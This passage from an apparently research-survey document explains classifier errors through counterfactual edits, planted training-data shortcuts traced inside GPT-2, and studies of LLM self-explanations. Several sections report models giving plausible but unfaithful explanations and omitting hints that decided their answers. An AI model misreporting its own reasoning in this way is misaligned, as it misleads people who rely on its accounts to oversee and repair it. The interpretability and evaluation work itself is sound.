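"No" in the table means that the test did not establish that the model depends on the pattern, though it still might. The pattern in the last row has the highest odds ratio, but it is so rare that only 27 pairs of original and edited texts were available to test it. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, well over the 3-point threshold, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −17 to +2. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that their test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They still think the result probably reflects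 a real lack of dependence, but the interval includes a drop as large as the one for shared words, so a substantial effect remains possible.

Similarly, RoBERTa may depend weakly on some of the patterns that it appears to ignore. It depended on negation in the hypothesis but apparently not on the narrower pattern with "no" or "none", although every pair that fits the narrower pattern also fits the broader one. The narrower pattern had only 78 pairs, compared with 421 for the broader one, so an effect of the same relative size would usually fail to reach significance.

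### What else an edit changes

One of GPT-4o's edits concerns temples in Nepal. According to the premise, both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown".

The two sentences still contradict each other, and the program no longer finds negation in the hypothesis. But "cannot" is also a negation, which the program misses because its list includes "can't" and "not" but leaves out "cannot". A classifier that associates negation in general with contradiction could respond to "cannot" in the same way, so this edit might underestimate how much the classifier depends on negation.

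Edits can also make a model seem more dependent on a pattern than it is, if they affect which label is correct. A reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that the original label was still correct for 94, including 45 of the 50 for natural language inference. In the other five, the relation had shifted slightly towards neutral, so a good classifier should become less confident in the original label. If its probability for that label fell by 80 points in a tenth of the pairs and didn't change in the rest, the average drop would be 8 points, about as large as BERT's drop for negation. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the reviewer counted borderline cases as failures, but drops of this size need careful checking.

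Ravuru and Srivastava also applied their method to CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. Both classifiers met the standard for all ten patterns, and the drops were much larger than before. BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 67 points when GPT-4o removed insults such as "idiot", by 49 when it removed terms about sexual orientation, by 43 for religious terms and by 24 for interjections.

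These figures don't show the effect of each pattern separately. If a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together. A comment that called Muslims stupid would lose both the religious term and the insult, and the resulting drop would count towards both patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe their figures as upper bounds. In a stricter test, they removed one pattern at a time and kept the others. BERT still depended on nine of the ten patterns, and only interjections failed the test (p = 0.068).

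A model can also depend on a pattern that isn't a shortcut. The word "idiot" is a fairly good reason to call a comment toxic, while a mention of religion isn't. The edits can show that BERT uses both, but someone still has to decide which it should use.

### When several words carry the same signal

Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns for each of two film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2. Nearly all were lists of words such as "terrible" or "excellent". Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns had enough examples to test. Surprisingly, removing them changed BERT's probability by an average of only 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2, and none met the standard for dependence.

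They take this as a sign that the test works, since sentiment words are part of the task and not shortcuts. They also describe the patterns as correlations that the model has "learned to ignore", but a sentiment classifier is unlikely to have learned to ignore "terrible". BERT may not have needed the words that GPT-4o removed, because the edited review had to remain negative and so still contained other signs of a negative opinion. The IMDB reviews in the experiment averaged 231 words, which left plenty of room for such signs.

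*Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with the sentence "This movie is excellent and marvelous", in which either adjective can make up for the loss of the other.

Suppose a classifier adds 2 points for each of these adjectives and ignores all other words.

| Version | Points | Probability of positive |
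|---|---:|---:|
| Both adjectives | 4 | 0.98 |
| Either adjective removed | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both adjectives removed | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing either word lowers the probability by 10 points, but removing both lowers it by 48, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. If "excellent" had been the only adjective, removing it would have lowered the probability by 38 points, even though the classifier gives the word the same weight in every case. No single edit would change the label, and an analyst who made only single edits might conclude that the word barely matters.

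Cheng and colleagues found the same effect in reviews of Kindle books. They grouped sentences by how many more positive than negative words they contained, not counting the word under study. A positive word had an average effect of 0.547 on the sentiment label when the numbers were equal, but only 0.239 when there were three more positive than negative words. These are estimated effects on the reference label, not on a classifier's output, but the same reasoning applies to both.

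They propose two other measures. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it. If the word can only make a positive label more likely, their formulas simplify to

necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Necessity is the chance that removing the word from a positive text would make the text no longer positive. Sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a negative text that lacks it would make the text positive. In the example, the necessity of "excellent" falls from 0.43 when it is the only adjective to 0.10 when it is next to "marvelous", while its sufficiency rises from 0.76 to 0.85. Sufficiency therefore still shows that the word is important when another word repeats its signal, while necessity, like the simple effect, understates its importance.

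Cheng and colleagues used both measures to pick out words related to the label only by coincidence, then checked these words against human judgements. For IMDB, 39% of the words were right, compared with 35% for a method based on simple effects. On one of two toxicity datasets, however, 29% were right, compared with 42% for the simple-effects method. When the researchers also trained a model on words people had already judged, the new measures did better on all four datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, keeps the two measures and changes how the classifier learns from them.

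The formulas assume that a word always shifts the label in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" can break this assumption. Adding "excellent" to a sentence without these words makes it more positive, but adding it after "hardly" may have a different effect. Rules about negation would therefore need another approach.

The most reliable remedy is to edit combinations of words, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten words that may carry the same signal have 1,024 possible combinations. An analyst can limit the work by removing each word alone and then all of them together. If removing them all has a much larger effect than the single removals added together, the words probably stand in for one another. If removing them all has no effect, the analyst has better grounds for saying that the classifier doesn't need them, as long as the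 edit doesn't reintroduce the signal in other words.

### Testing a method on a known shortcut

Edits can test the rules a method has found, but they can't reveal the rules it missed. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* with a method that masks words, starting with those that seem least important, until the prediction changes. The words still visible just before the change become the rule's condition.

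One rule for a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI was that "never" in the hypothesis leads to "contradiction". On a second, harder dataset, the model predicted "contradiction" for 80% of the pairs with "never" in the hypothesis. This rule agrees with earlier research on negation, which is reassuring, but the method would be of little use if it found only familiar rules. Another rule, that "soon" leads to "neutral", was new, and Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure for validating new rules.

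Planting a shortcut in the training data gives researchers a known correct answer to check explanations against. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol for text classification. They trained models on data with artificial words that gave away the label, then checked whether methods that score each word's importance ranked those words highest. According to Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and was very sensitive to the method's settings. A method that finds a single planted word may therefore miss a shortcut that consists of two words in a certain order.

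The test is fair only if the model has learned the shortcut, which researchers can check by adding the planted word to texts with the opposite label. The test also needs a second model trained without the shortcut. If the method names the planted word for both models, it may be selecting the word because it looks strange, not because of what the model has learned.

Earlier work of this kind mainly used images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that explanations often missed a planted shortcut when users didn't know what to look for, particularly if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also gave false alarms for models that didn't rely on the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) criticizes how that study measured success and reports that explanations often do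 contain information about the shortcut, though in a form that people can't see. Both results suggest that someone who reads an explanation to understand an error may miss the shortcut.

Shortcuts planted in text are often easy to find. Nobody starts a real review with "ten nine eight seven", so the phrase has no other meaning and always appears in the same place. A method should at least be able to find such a phrase, but doing so doesn't show whether the other rules on its list are correct, because the researchers know only about the shortcut they added.

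### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues planted a more natural shortcut in IMDB reviews by replacing actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify short extracts from the reviews. The planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews.

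To find out whether GPT-2 had learned the shortcut, they put each name into test reviews of both kinds. The table shows the accuracy.

| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 33% | 70% | 87% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Only the name had changed, so GPT-2 must have depended on it. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every review with a misleading name. In another experiment, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points, although the names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the usual label 80% of the time.

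Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carried the name's influence. They used path patching, which compares three runs of the model:

1. The model reads a positive review with the "bad" actor's name.
2. It reads the same review with a random name, and the researchers record the output of each component.
3. It reads the first version again, but the researchers replace the output of one component with the recorded output from the second run.

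If the third run moves the model's preference back towards "positive", the replaced component helped carry the name's influence. The largest changes came from a few attention heads in the last layers, which move information from one position in a text to another. One head gave more attention to the planted names than to random ones, and passed on information that favoured the associated label. Eshuijs and colleagues patched the inputs to these heads to trace the information further back, mainly to the first of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They conclude that these layers add features to the name, and that the later heads turn those features into evidence for a label.

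Two further experiments tested this account. In the first, the model read reviews with a random name, but the researchers copied in the recorded signals that the "bad" name had sent along this route. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the "bad" name itself was in the text. The route therefore accounts for about 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews, and for 69% on negative reviews, where the name helps the model.

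In the second experiment, they switched off the attention heads. Misleading names then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points, down from 30, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than 1 point. Most of the remaining loss came from the "good" name, which still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the "bad" name on positive reviews.

This comes closer to explaining how the model reaches its output than any rule about words can. But it required a known shortcut, a specially trained model and pairs of texts that differed in a single name. Most analysts start with only a list of errors.

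Eshuijs and colleagues developed a scoring method for cases where the shortcut is unknown. Head-based Token Attribution finds the attention heads that push most strongly towards a label and calculates where in the text their information came from. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME in their experiments. Both methods scored planted names higher than random names in most cases, but the gap was wider with the new method, which would make it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing which names were planted.

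The test covered only actors' names and a model that reads from left to right. In such a model, the position of a full stop can hold information about the whole sentence before it. A high score for the full stop could therefore mean that the model used the whole sentence, but an analyst who saw only the score might report the full stop as a shortcut.

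## When a language model explains its own wrong answers

Eshuijs and colleagues needed a planted shortcut and access to every component of GPT-2 to trace an actor's name through the model. When a language model classifies texts by following written instructions, an analyst can simply ask it why it chose a label. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation. It comes from the model that made the error, whereas ErrorMap's categories come from a separate analyst model. A self-explanation is usually plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the model chose the label.

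### Turning a stated reason into a rule

Suppose a news article reports that two investors are competing to buy a football club. The reference label is "business", but the model outputs "sport" and adds, "I chose sport because it describes a competition". This explanation implies that the model also labels other articles "sport" if they describe a competition. But the mention of a football club is an equally plausible reason for the error. Two counterfactual edits to the article can help distinguish between these reasons.

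| Edited article | Label if the competition matters | Label if the club matters |
|---|---|---|
| One investor buys a football club | Business | Sport |
| Two investors compete to buy a brewery | Sport | Business |

If each edit changes the label to "business", the original label depended on both features. If neither does, either feature may be enough, or something else may be the cause. To test the rule on other articles, the analyst also has to decide what counts as a competition, since an election or a price war might qualify.

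A language model's stated reason for a label may not be what caused it to choose that label. The model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, based on the text so far. If it gives the label first, that text includes both the article and the word "sport" when it starts to explain. It can then write a good argument for "sport" from general knowledge of sports articles, and nothing in the procedure ties this argument to the computation that produced the label. The argument may well match the real cause when the label is right, because the article then contains good reasons for it. But an article contains few good reasons for a wrong label, and the real cause may be a stray word that nobody would offer as a reason.

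*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also points out that asking for an explanation can change the prediction. An analyst who adds "explain your choice" to the instructions may therefore be studying a slightly different classifier from the one that made the errors.

### Guessing the model's next answer

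Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations help to predict what a model will do. They used 18 models, from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Most cases were records turned into short texts, such as a description of a patient who may have heart disease. Each test had four steps:

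1. The model reads a record and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
2. The researchers pick a similar record from the same dataset, usually one that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both records and the first answer. It guesses the first model's answer to the second record, once without the explanation and once with it.
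4. The researchers compare both guesses with the answer the first model actually gives.

This is a form of simulatability. Since a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculate the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. Explanations from every one of the 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

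Much of this help doesn't require a model to know anything special about itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across five families of models, the replacements gave roughly 88% to 95% of the original gain. The difference was statistically significant in every family, so self-explanations seem to contain some information that another model lacks. But most of their value comes from being a sensible argument for the answer.

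The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Without an explanation, predictors too often guessed that changing a record would change the answer. For example, gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in 18% when it had the explanation.

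### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong when they have it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, both small open models, and in around 7% for leading models. The term is a little too strong, because the predictors might also have guessed wrong without the explanation.

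In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

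Some failures might reflect inconsistent answers. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues therefore ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well an ideal predictor would do by always guessing the model's most common answer.

| Model | Measured normalised gain | Highest possible, given inconsistent answers |
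|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Inconsistency accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's. Poor explanations may not account for all of the rest, because a predictor can also misapply a good explanation.

The main limitation of these results for error analysis is that they pool right and wrong answers. The models were right only about 58% of the time on the tasks that have a correct answer, so many errors are included. But an overall gain of 10 points could come from a gain of about 17 points when the model explained a right answer and no gain when it explained a wrong one. The average therefore doesn't show that explanations of errors are informative.

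Records with a fixed list of features are also simpler than ordinary prose. On a set of written questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gain was only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The subject matter may partly explain this, since the gain was also low for moral dilemmas (6.0%, against 42.8% for diabetes records). For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made the predictors less accurate.

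### Comparing stated reasons with internal representations

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internals instead. It starts with a list of concepts for a dataset, such as "financial markets" or "athletic competitions" for AG News, and checks a self-explanation in three steps.

First, another language model, Qwen3-32B, identifies which concepts the explanation names. Second, the researchers test whether each of these concepts affects the label. They average the model's internal vectors over texts that contain the concept, and subtract the average over texts that don't. The result is a direction that represents the concept. While the model processes the article, they subtract more and more of this direction from its internal vectors and record the probability of the label it chose. A concept matters if the probability changes steadily enough to pass a significance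 test (p below 0.01). Third, they calculate

faithfulness = named concepts that matter / all named concepts.

(Read literally, their formula counts a concept only if removing it makes the label more probable. This is presumably a slip in the sign, since a reason for a label should make it more probable.)

In their AG News example, the explanation names "sport event" and "athletic competition". Both matter, so it scores 1. This explanation is close to the invented reason about a competition, and here the internal test supports it. Their other example comes from Ledgar, a dataset of contract clauses. The explanation names obligations after termination, how long surviving terms last, and payment obligations that survive. Only two of these three concepts matter, so it scores 0.67, though a lawyer might find all three equally convincing.

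Unlike Mayne and colleagues, Bhan and colleagues report the scores separately for right and wrong answers.

| Model | AG News, right | AG News, wrong | Ledgar, right | Ledgar, wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

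Explanations of right answers score higher in six of the eight comparisons, and Bhan and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions generally come with more faithful explanations. The pattern is clearer for Ledgar than for AG News, where three of the gaps are below 4 points and the fourth goes the other way. Gemma-2-27B was 88.9% accurate on AG News, so it made at most about 440 errors among 4,000 articles, and its gap of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. The score depends more on the model and the dataset than on whether the answer is right.

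The score misses two faults that matter when a model explains its errors. Qwen3-32B checks the explanation only for concepts that occur in the article, so if a model justified "sport" by mentioning a match that the article never describes, this false reason would not lower the score. An explanation can also get a score of 1 if it names one minor concept but omits the main cause of the label.

Bhan and colleagues also found that Gemma-2-2B's unfaithful explanations often cited business concepts, such as "companies", for the label "world", and vice versa. They take their method's rejection of such counterintuitive reasons as a sign that it is reliable. But a classifier that confuses business with world news might really be using "companies" as evidence for "world", in which case the explanation would be faithful even though it seems implausible.

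The method can also help to locate errors in questions that need two steps. To name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model has to identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country. For 43% of Gemma-2-27B's wrong answers to such questions, the explanation named the correct intermediate answer and the researchers also detected it in the model's internal vectors. This suggests that the model failed at the second step. For another 12.5%, the explanation named the correct intermediate answer but the researchers did not detect it in the vectors. Both kinds of explanation would look equally good to a reader. This test is weaker than the one for classification, because finding a name in the internal vectors doesn't prove that the model used it.

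The gap in faithfulness between explanations of right and wrong answers can vary greatly with the model and the prompt. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines another task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing. With ordinary prompts, Claude 4.6's explanations were much more faithful when its answer was right, with a gap of 0.47 on the paper's measure. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the gap to 0.09. For ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1, the gap was never more than 0.05.

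*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) also compares explanations of right and wrong answers, in text classification. It checks the explanations against the evidence that a simple linear classifier finds in the text, and reports systematic differences between the two groups. These differences could help to flag doubtful answers. But the language model may have based its answer on words other than those the linear classifier treats as evidence.

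### Training a model to explain itself

If models explain themselves badly, developers could train them to do better. Li, Guo and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026) by running experiments on a model and then training a copy to predict the results.

One experiment used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B". The researchers recorded the model's answer with and without the hint, and trained a copy of the model to describe how the answer would change if the hint were removed. They chose this test because earlier work had found that models often do not mention a hint that determined their answer.

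| Model that predicts Qwen3-8B's answers | Exactly right |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that a hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that the hint changed the answer in about half of them. After training, it did much better than a different model given the same training. They interpret this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

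In a second experiment, the trained model described what kind of text activates a given feature, a direction in the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model acted as judge, scoring each description against an existing label for that feature. Li and colleagues then reread 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible score. Only about 27% were plain mistakes by the trained model. In 43.5% the existing label was wrong or vague, in 11% the judge had made a mistake, and 18% concerned features that activate too rarely to describe well. For example, one feature activated on phrases like "rather than". The trained model correctly described these as comparisons or contrasts, but the existing label referred to computing terms.

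More than half of these apparent failures thus came from mistakes in the labels or by the judge, like a classifier's "errors" on mislabelled reviews. But the recheck covered only the lowest scores, so it could only make the trained model look better. Some high scores may also be undeserved, because a description can agree with a bad label.

Li and colleagues don't separate right from wrong answers either. They chose the hinted letter at random, so most hints pointed to a wrong answer, and many of the changed answers were probably errors with a known cause. A separate measure of how well the trained model predicted those errors would be useful. The question also names the suspected cause, which an analyst with an unexplained error doesn't have. Once the analyst suspects a hint, removing it and running the model again is more reliable than asking the model about it.

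*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers tasks closer to ordinary classification. The researchers used a method that scores each word's importance to produce one-word explanations, then trained models to give the same ones. The models' explanations became more faithful, and the improvement partly carried over to longer explanations and to classification tasks not used in training. However, the explanations used for training are only as good as the scoring method, and such methods often give conflicting results.

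### One explanation of one error

GPT-5.2's results suggest that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour but can also mislead anyone who relies on them. Its explanations reduced the predictors' error rate from 27.5% to 18%, yet in 7.7% of cases all five predictors were wrong even with the explanation. A developer who reads a single explanation of an error can't tell from the wording whether it is informative or misleading.

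The model's stated confidence helps little. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved predictions by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. But models reported low confidence in only about 2% of cases, and they were right more often in those cases (68%) than when they reported high confidence (57%).

A developer can learn more from many explanations than from one. If a model explains 30 errors and cites a competition in 20 of them, the developer has a good hypothesis to test with edits like the one about the brewery. Occasional mistakes in the explanations matter less in a count like this. But collecting more explanations doesn't help if they all leave out the same cause. Untrained Qwen3-8B seldom predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, so a thousand of its explanations would probably still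 give the impression that hints hardly matter.

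## Whether explanations of errors help people and improve classifiers

Developers usually want to explain a classifier's errors in order to fix them. A developer who believes that a classifier fails on reviews with "hardly" can add more such reviews to the training data and see whether accuracy rises. A rise can seem to support the explanation. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used their rules to build better systems and write that this "proved the quality" of what they had learned from the rules.

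The inference is weak because usefulness and faithfulness are separate, and because more training data often helps whatever the reason for choosing it. Suppose an explanation has an even chance of being right, and that retraining improves the classifier 95% of the time if it is right and 85% of the time if it is wrong. An improvement then raises the chance that the explanation is right from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85) = 53%. A comparison that wrong explanations seldom win would be more informative. If data chosen with the explanation beat random data 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, a win raises the chance to 75%. (All these figures are invented.)

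### What to compare a repair with

A fair test adds the same amount of new data in each condition and changes only how the developer chooses it. Three comparisons are useful:

- *Random texts* show how much of the improvement comes from having more data.
- *Texts on which the classifier is least confident* show whether the explanation finds useful texts better than the classifier's own probabilities do, which cost nothing to obtain.
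- *The raw error examples*, given without a description to whoever writes or collects the new texts, show whether the description adds anything to the examples it summarises.

Menon and Srivastava made all three comparisons for DISCERN, though in two separate experiments. Hedderich and colleagues compared PREMISE only with random texts, and Gao and colleagues made none of the three.

### PREMISE against random sentences

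In the name recognition experiment, adding training sentences chosen with PREMISE's patterns led to a higher F1 than adding random sentences (0.67 against 0.62), even though there were at most 250 of them. Hedderich and colleagues repeated the sampling and training 20 times, and the standard errors of the two averages were 0.003 and 0.005, so the gap is not due to chance.

The patterns were therefore useful, but a random sample of sentences that the system got wrong might have worked as well. PREMISE's patterns select sentences on which the system tends to fail, whereas a random sentence may contain no names at all. Testing a random sample of errors would have shown whether the patterns help more than the errors alone. The scoring may also have favored the patterns. The starting score of 0.61 comes from the development data in which PREMISE found its patterns. If the later scores come from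 the same data, the patterns were chosen to fit the errors that the experiment then counted.

Even a gain over random data does not show that the system had a weakness, because the system may only have learned the second dataset's labelling convention from a few sentences with "Wall Street".

### DISCERN with and without descriptions

For each cluster whose description passed its test, Menon and Srivastava had GPT-3.5 write up to 100 new texts. One version of the prompt contained examples from the cluster, and the other also contained DISCERN's description. The prompts were otherwise nearly identical, so comparing them is a good test of what the description contributes. They then retrained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with the new texts added. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over five runs.

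| Dataset | Texts added | Before | Examples only | Examples and description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC | 500 | 58.48% | 77.09% | 77.20% |
| TREC | 1,000 | 58.48% | 78.04% | 79.21% |
| AG News | 500 | 75.80% | 80.03% | 80.39% |
| AG News | 1,000 | 75.80% | 80.68% | 83.44% |
| Covid tweets | 500 | 47.68% | 51.07% | 51.55% |
| Covid tweets | 1,000 | 47.68% | 48.08% | 49.06% |

Averaged over the six rows, accuracy rose by 9.5 points with descriptions and by 8.5 points without them. On TREC with 500 texts, accuracy rose by almost 19 points, from 58% to 77%, but the description contributed only 0.11 points of that gain. The description clearly helped only on AG News with 1,000 texts, where it added 2.76 points and the results varied by only about one point between runs. Across all six rows, the advantage of descriptions was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

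Error rates in the problem clusters also fell without descriptions. On TREC, the median error rate fell from 100% to 3% with examples only and to 0% with descriptions. For the tweets, it fell from 73% to 31% with examples only and to 28% with descriptions.

All these figures probably overstate the benefit of retraining. Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the same validation set that supplied the examples in GPT-3.5's prompts, so the new training texts imitated some of the texts used to measure accuracy. This affects both versions, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than each version's gain over the starting accuracy.

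Evidence is mixed on whether more accurate descriptions of errors improve classifiers more. On AG News with 1,000 texts, DISCERN's refined descriptions gave higher accuracy than its first attempts (83.44% against 80.96%), but the gap almost disappeared when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions (86.85% against 86.44%). On TREC, GPT-4's first attempts gave higher accuracy than its refined descriptions (81.12% against 79.62%). Replacing the descriptions with keywords lowered accuracy on TREC to 75.69%, 2.35 points below using examples alone. A poor summary can therefore be worse than none, but a summary's effect on accuracy does not reliably show whether it is correct.

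Retraining can also lower accuracy. RoBERTa-large, a bigger classifier, was 55.1% accurate on the Covid tweets before retraining. When it was retrained with descriptions, its accuracy fell to 51.75% after 500 new texts and 47.64% after 1,000, and it fell further when it was retrained without descriptions. These drops don't prove that the descriptions were wrong, because the generated tweets may have been bad training data.

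### Choosing real texts by description or by uncertainty

In a second experiment, Menon and Srivastava used Mixtral to find texts that fitted DISCERN's descriptions in a large pool of real texts the classifier had not yet seen. They then added these texts, with their labels, to the training data. This worked better than adding random texts, especially on TREC and the Covid tweets.

Choosing the texts on which the classifier was least confident mostly worked even better, particularly with few added texts, though the descriptions gradually caught up as the number grew. Low confidence identifies texts the classifier can learn from, but it doesn't explain errors. A developer who only wants higher accuracy and can pay for a few hundred labels may therefore not need an explanation. A description has other uses, since a person can read it and decide that the real problem is the labels.

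### Repairs guided by learned rules

Many of the rules that Gao and colleagues learned for ViLBERT, the model that answers questions about pictures, concerned text in the picture, so they used 40 of the rules to send such questions to M4C, a model designed to read text in images. Accuracy rose from 68.75% to 69.44% on the development data from which they had learned the rules, but only from 69.64% to 69.82% on the test data.

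The rules redirected only 3.86% of the test questions, so the overall gain of 0.18 points corresponds to a gain of nearly 5 points on those questions. M4C was much less accurate than ViLBERT overall (55.28%), so redirecting the same number of random questions would probably lower accuracy by about half a point. Even without a control experiment, the rules seem to have found questions that M4C answers better than ViLBERT. This supports the diagnosis more directly than extra training data would, because the repair supplied the specific ability that ViLBERT was thought to lack.

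Gao and colleagues' other repair was less specific. The error rules for RoBERTa on questions about everyday knowledge suggested that it knew too little about American states, kitchens and other topics. They chose 11 of the most readable rules, collected Wikipedia sentences that contained the rules' keywords or more specific terms, and trained RoBERTa on these sentences before training it on the task again. Test accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.45%, or about one more correct answer in 300 questions. They didn't compare this with training on the same amount of randomly chosen Wikipedia text. Another method, which trained RoBERTa on artificial questions without using the error rules, reached 72.6%.

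### A study with 24 people

Menon and Srivastava also tested whether descriptions help people. They recruited 24 participants online and showed them either examples from a problem cluster or DISCERN's description of it. The participants then judged whether new texts had the cluster's characteristics. Some of these texts came from the cluster, while others came from outside it but resembled at least one text in it. Participants given descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, and those given examples were right 62.5% of the time. Those with descriptions also took slightly less time (177 seconds against 185) and rated the information more helpful (3.83 against 3.00).

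The study was small. If half the participants saw descriptions and each person judged six texts, the percentages correspond to 57 and 45 correct judgements out of 72. Treating the judgements as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 2 to 31 points. The true interval is probably wider because each person made several judgements.

Menon and Srivastava relate the task to simulatability, but the task didn't ask participants to predict the classifier's output. An answer counted as correct if it matched the text's cluster, whether or not the classifier had labelled the text correctly. The result therefore supports the claim that a sentence conveys a cluster's subject better than a few examples do, but it doesn't show that participants could tell when the classifier would fail.

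The difference matters if the description covers many texts that the classifier labels about as accurately as usual. In one version of the earlier invented example, the classifier did about as well on the 96 articles that fitted the description as on other Sci/Tech articles. Someone who could tell exactly which articles fitted the description would score 100% in a study like this one, but would be no better at predicting the classifier's errors.

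### Writing rules into the prompt

When the classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, developers can put an explanation directly into the prompt, with no retraining. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, automate this with a method called ERGO:

1. The model classifies a batch of 20 labelled texts.
2. It receives its right and wrong answers, identifies which labels it confused and why, and proposes rules for telling them apart.
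3. It rewrites the whole prompt, including the instructions, examples and rules.
4. After up to ten batches, ERGO keeps the prompt that did best on the validation set.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ERGO averaged 85.6% accuracy across eight datasets. DSPy and GEPA, which search through many versions of a prompt, averaged 85.7% and 85.4%, and a prompt containing 20 varied, labelled examples also averaged 85.6%. ERGO's diagnoses therefore gave no advantage overall, even though ERGO used around 200 labelled texts and the simplest method used only 20.

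The results behind this average differ greatly between datasets. CLINC150 consists of requests to a digital assistant, with 150 possible intents. ERGO made 125 errors on it over five runs, compared with 150 for DSPy, 153 for GEPA and 157 for the 20 examples. From one error, it had learned that a request to create or change something calls for a label such as "reminder_update", while a question about it calls for "reminder". Confusing these two labels was the most common error of the other methods. It accounted for 12 to 15 of their mistakes, so roughly half of ERGO's improvement came on the kind of error its rule addresses.

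On MASSIVE, a similar dataset with 60 intents, ERGO made 175 errors and the other methods made 150 to 156. Cui and colleagues link this to ambiguous annotation, because all the methods confused the same pairs of labels, such as turning a light on and making it brighter. But the two pairs they name made up about 10% to 12% of every method's errors, so they can explain at most about six of ERGO's 19 to 25 additional errors. The rest more likely came from rules that applied where they shouldn't. Cui and colleagues observe that ERGO's rules can be too specific and that they misfire when categories overlap.

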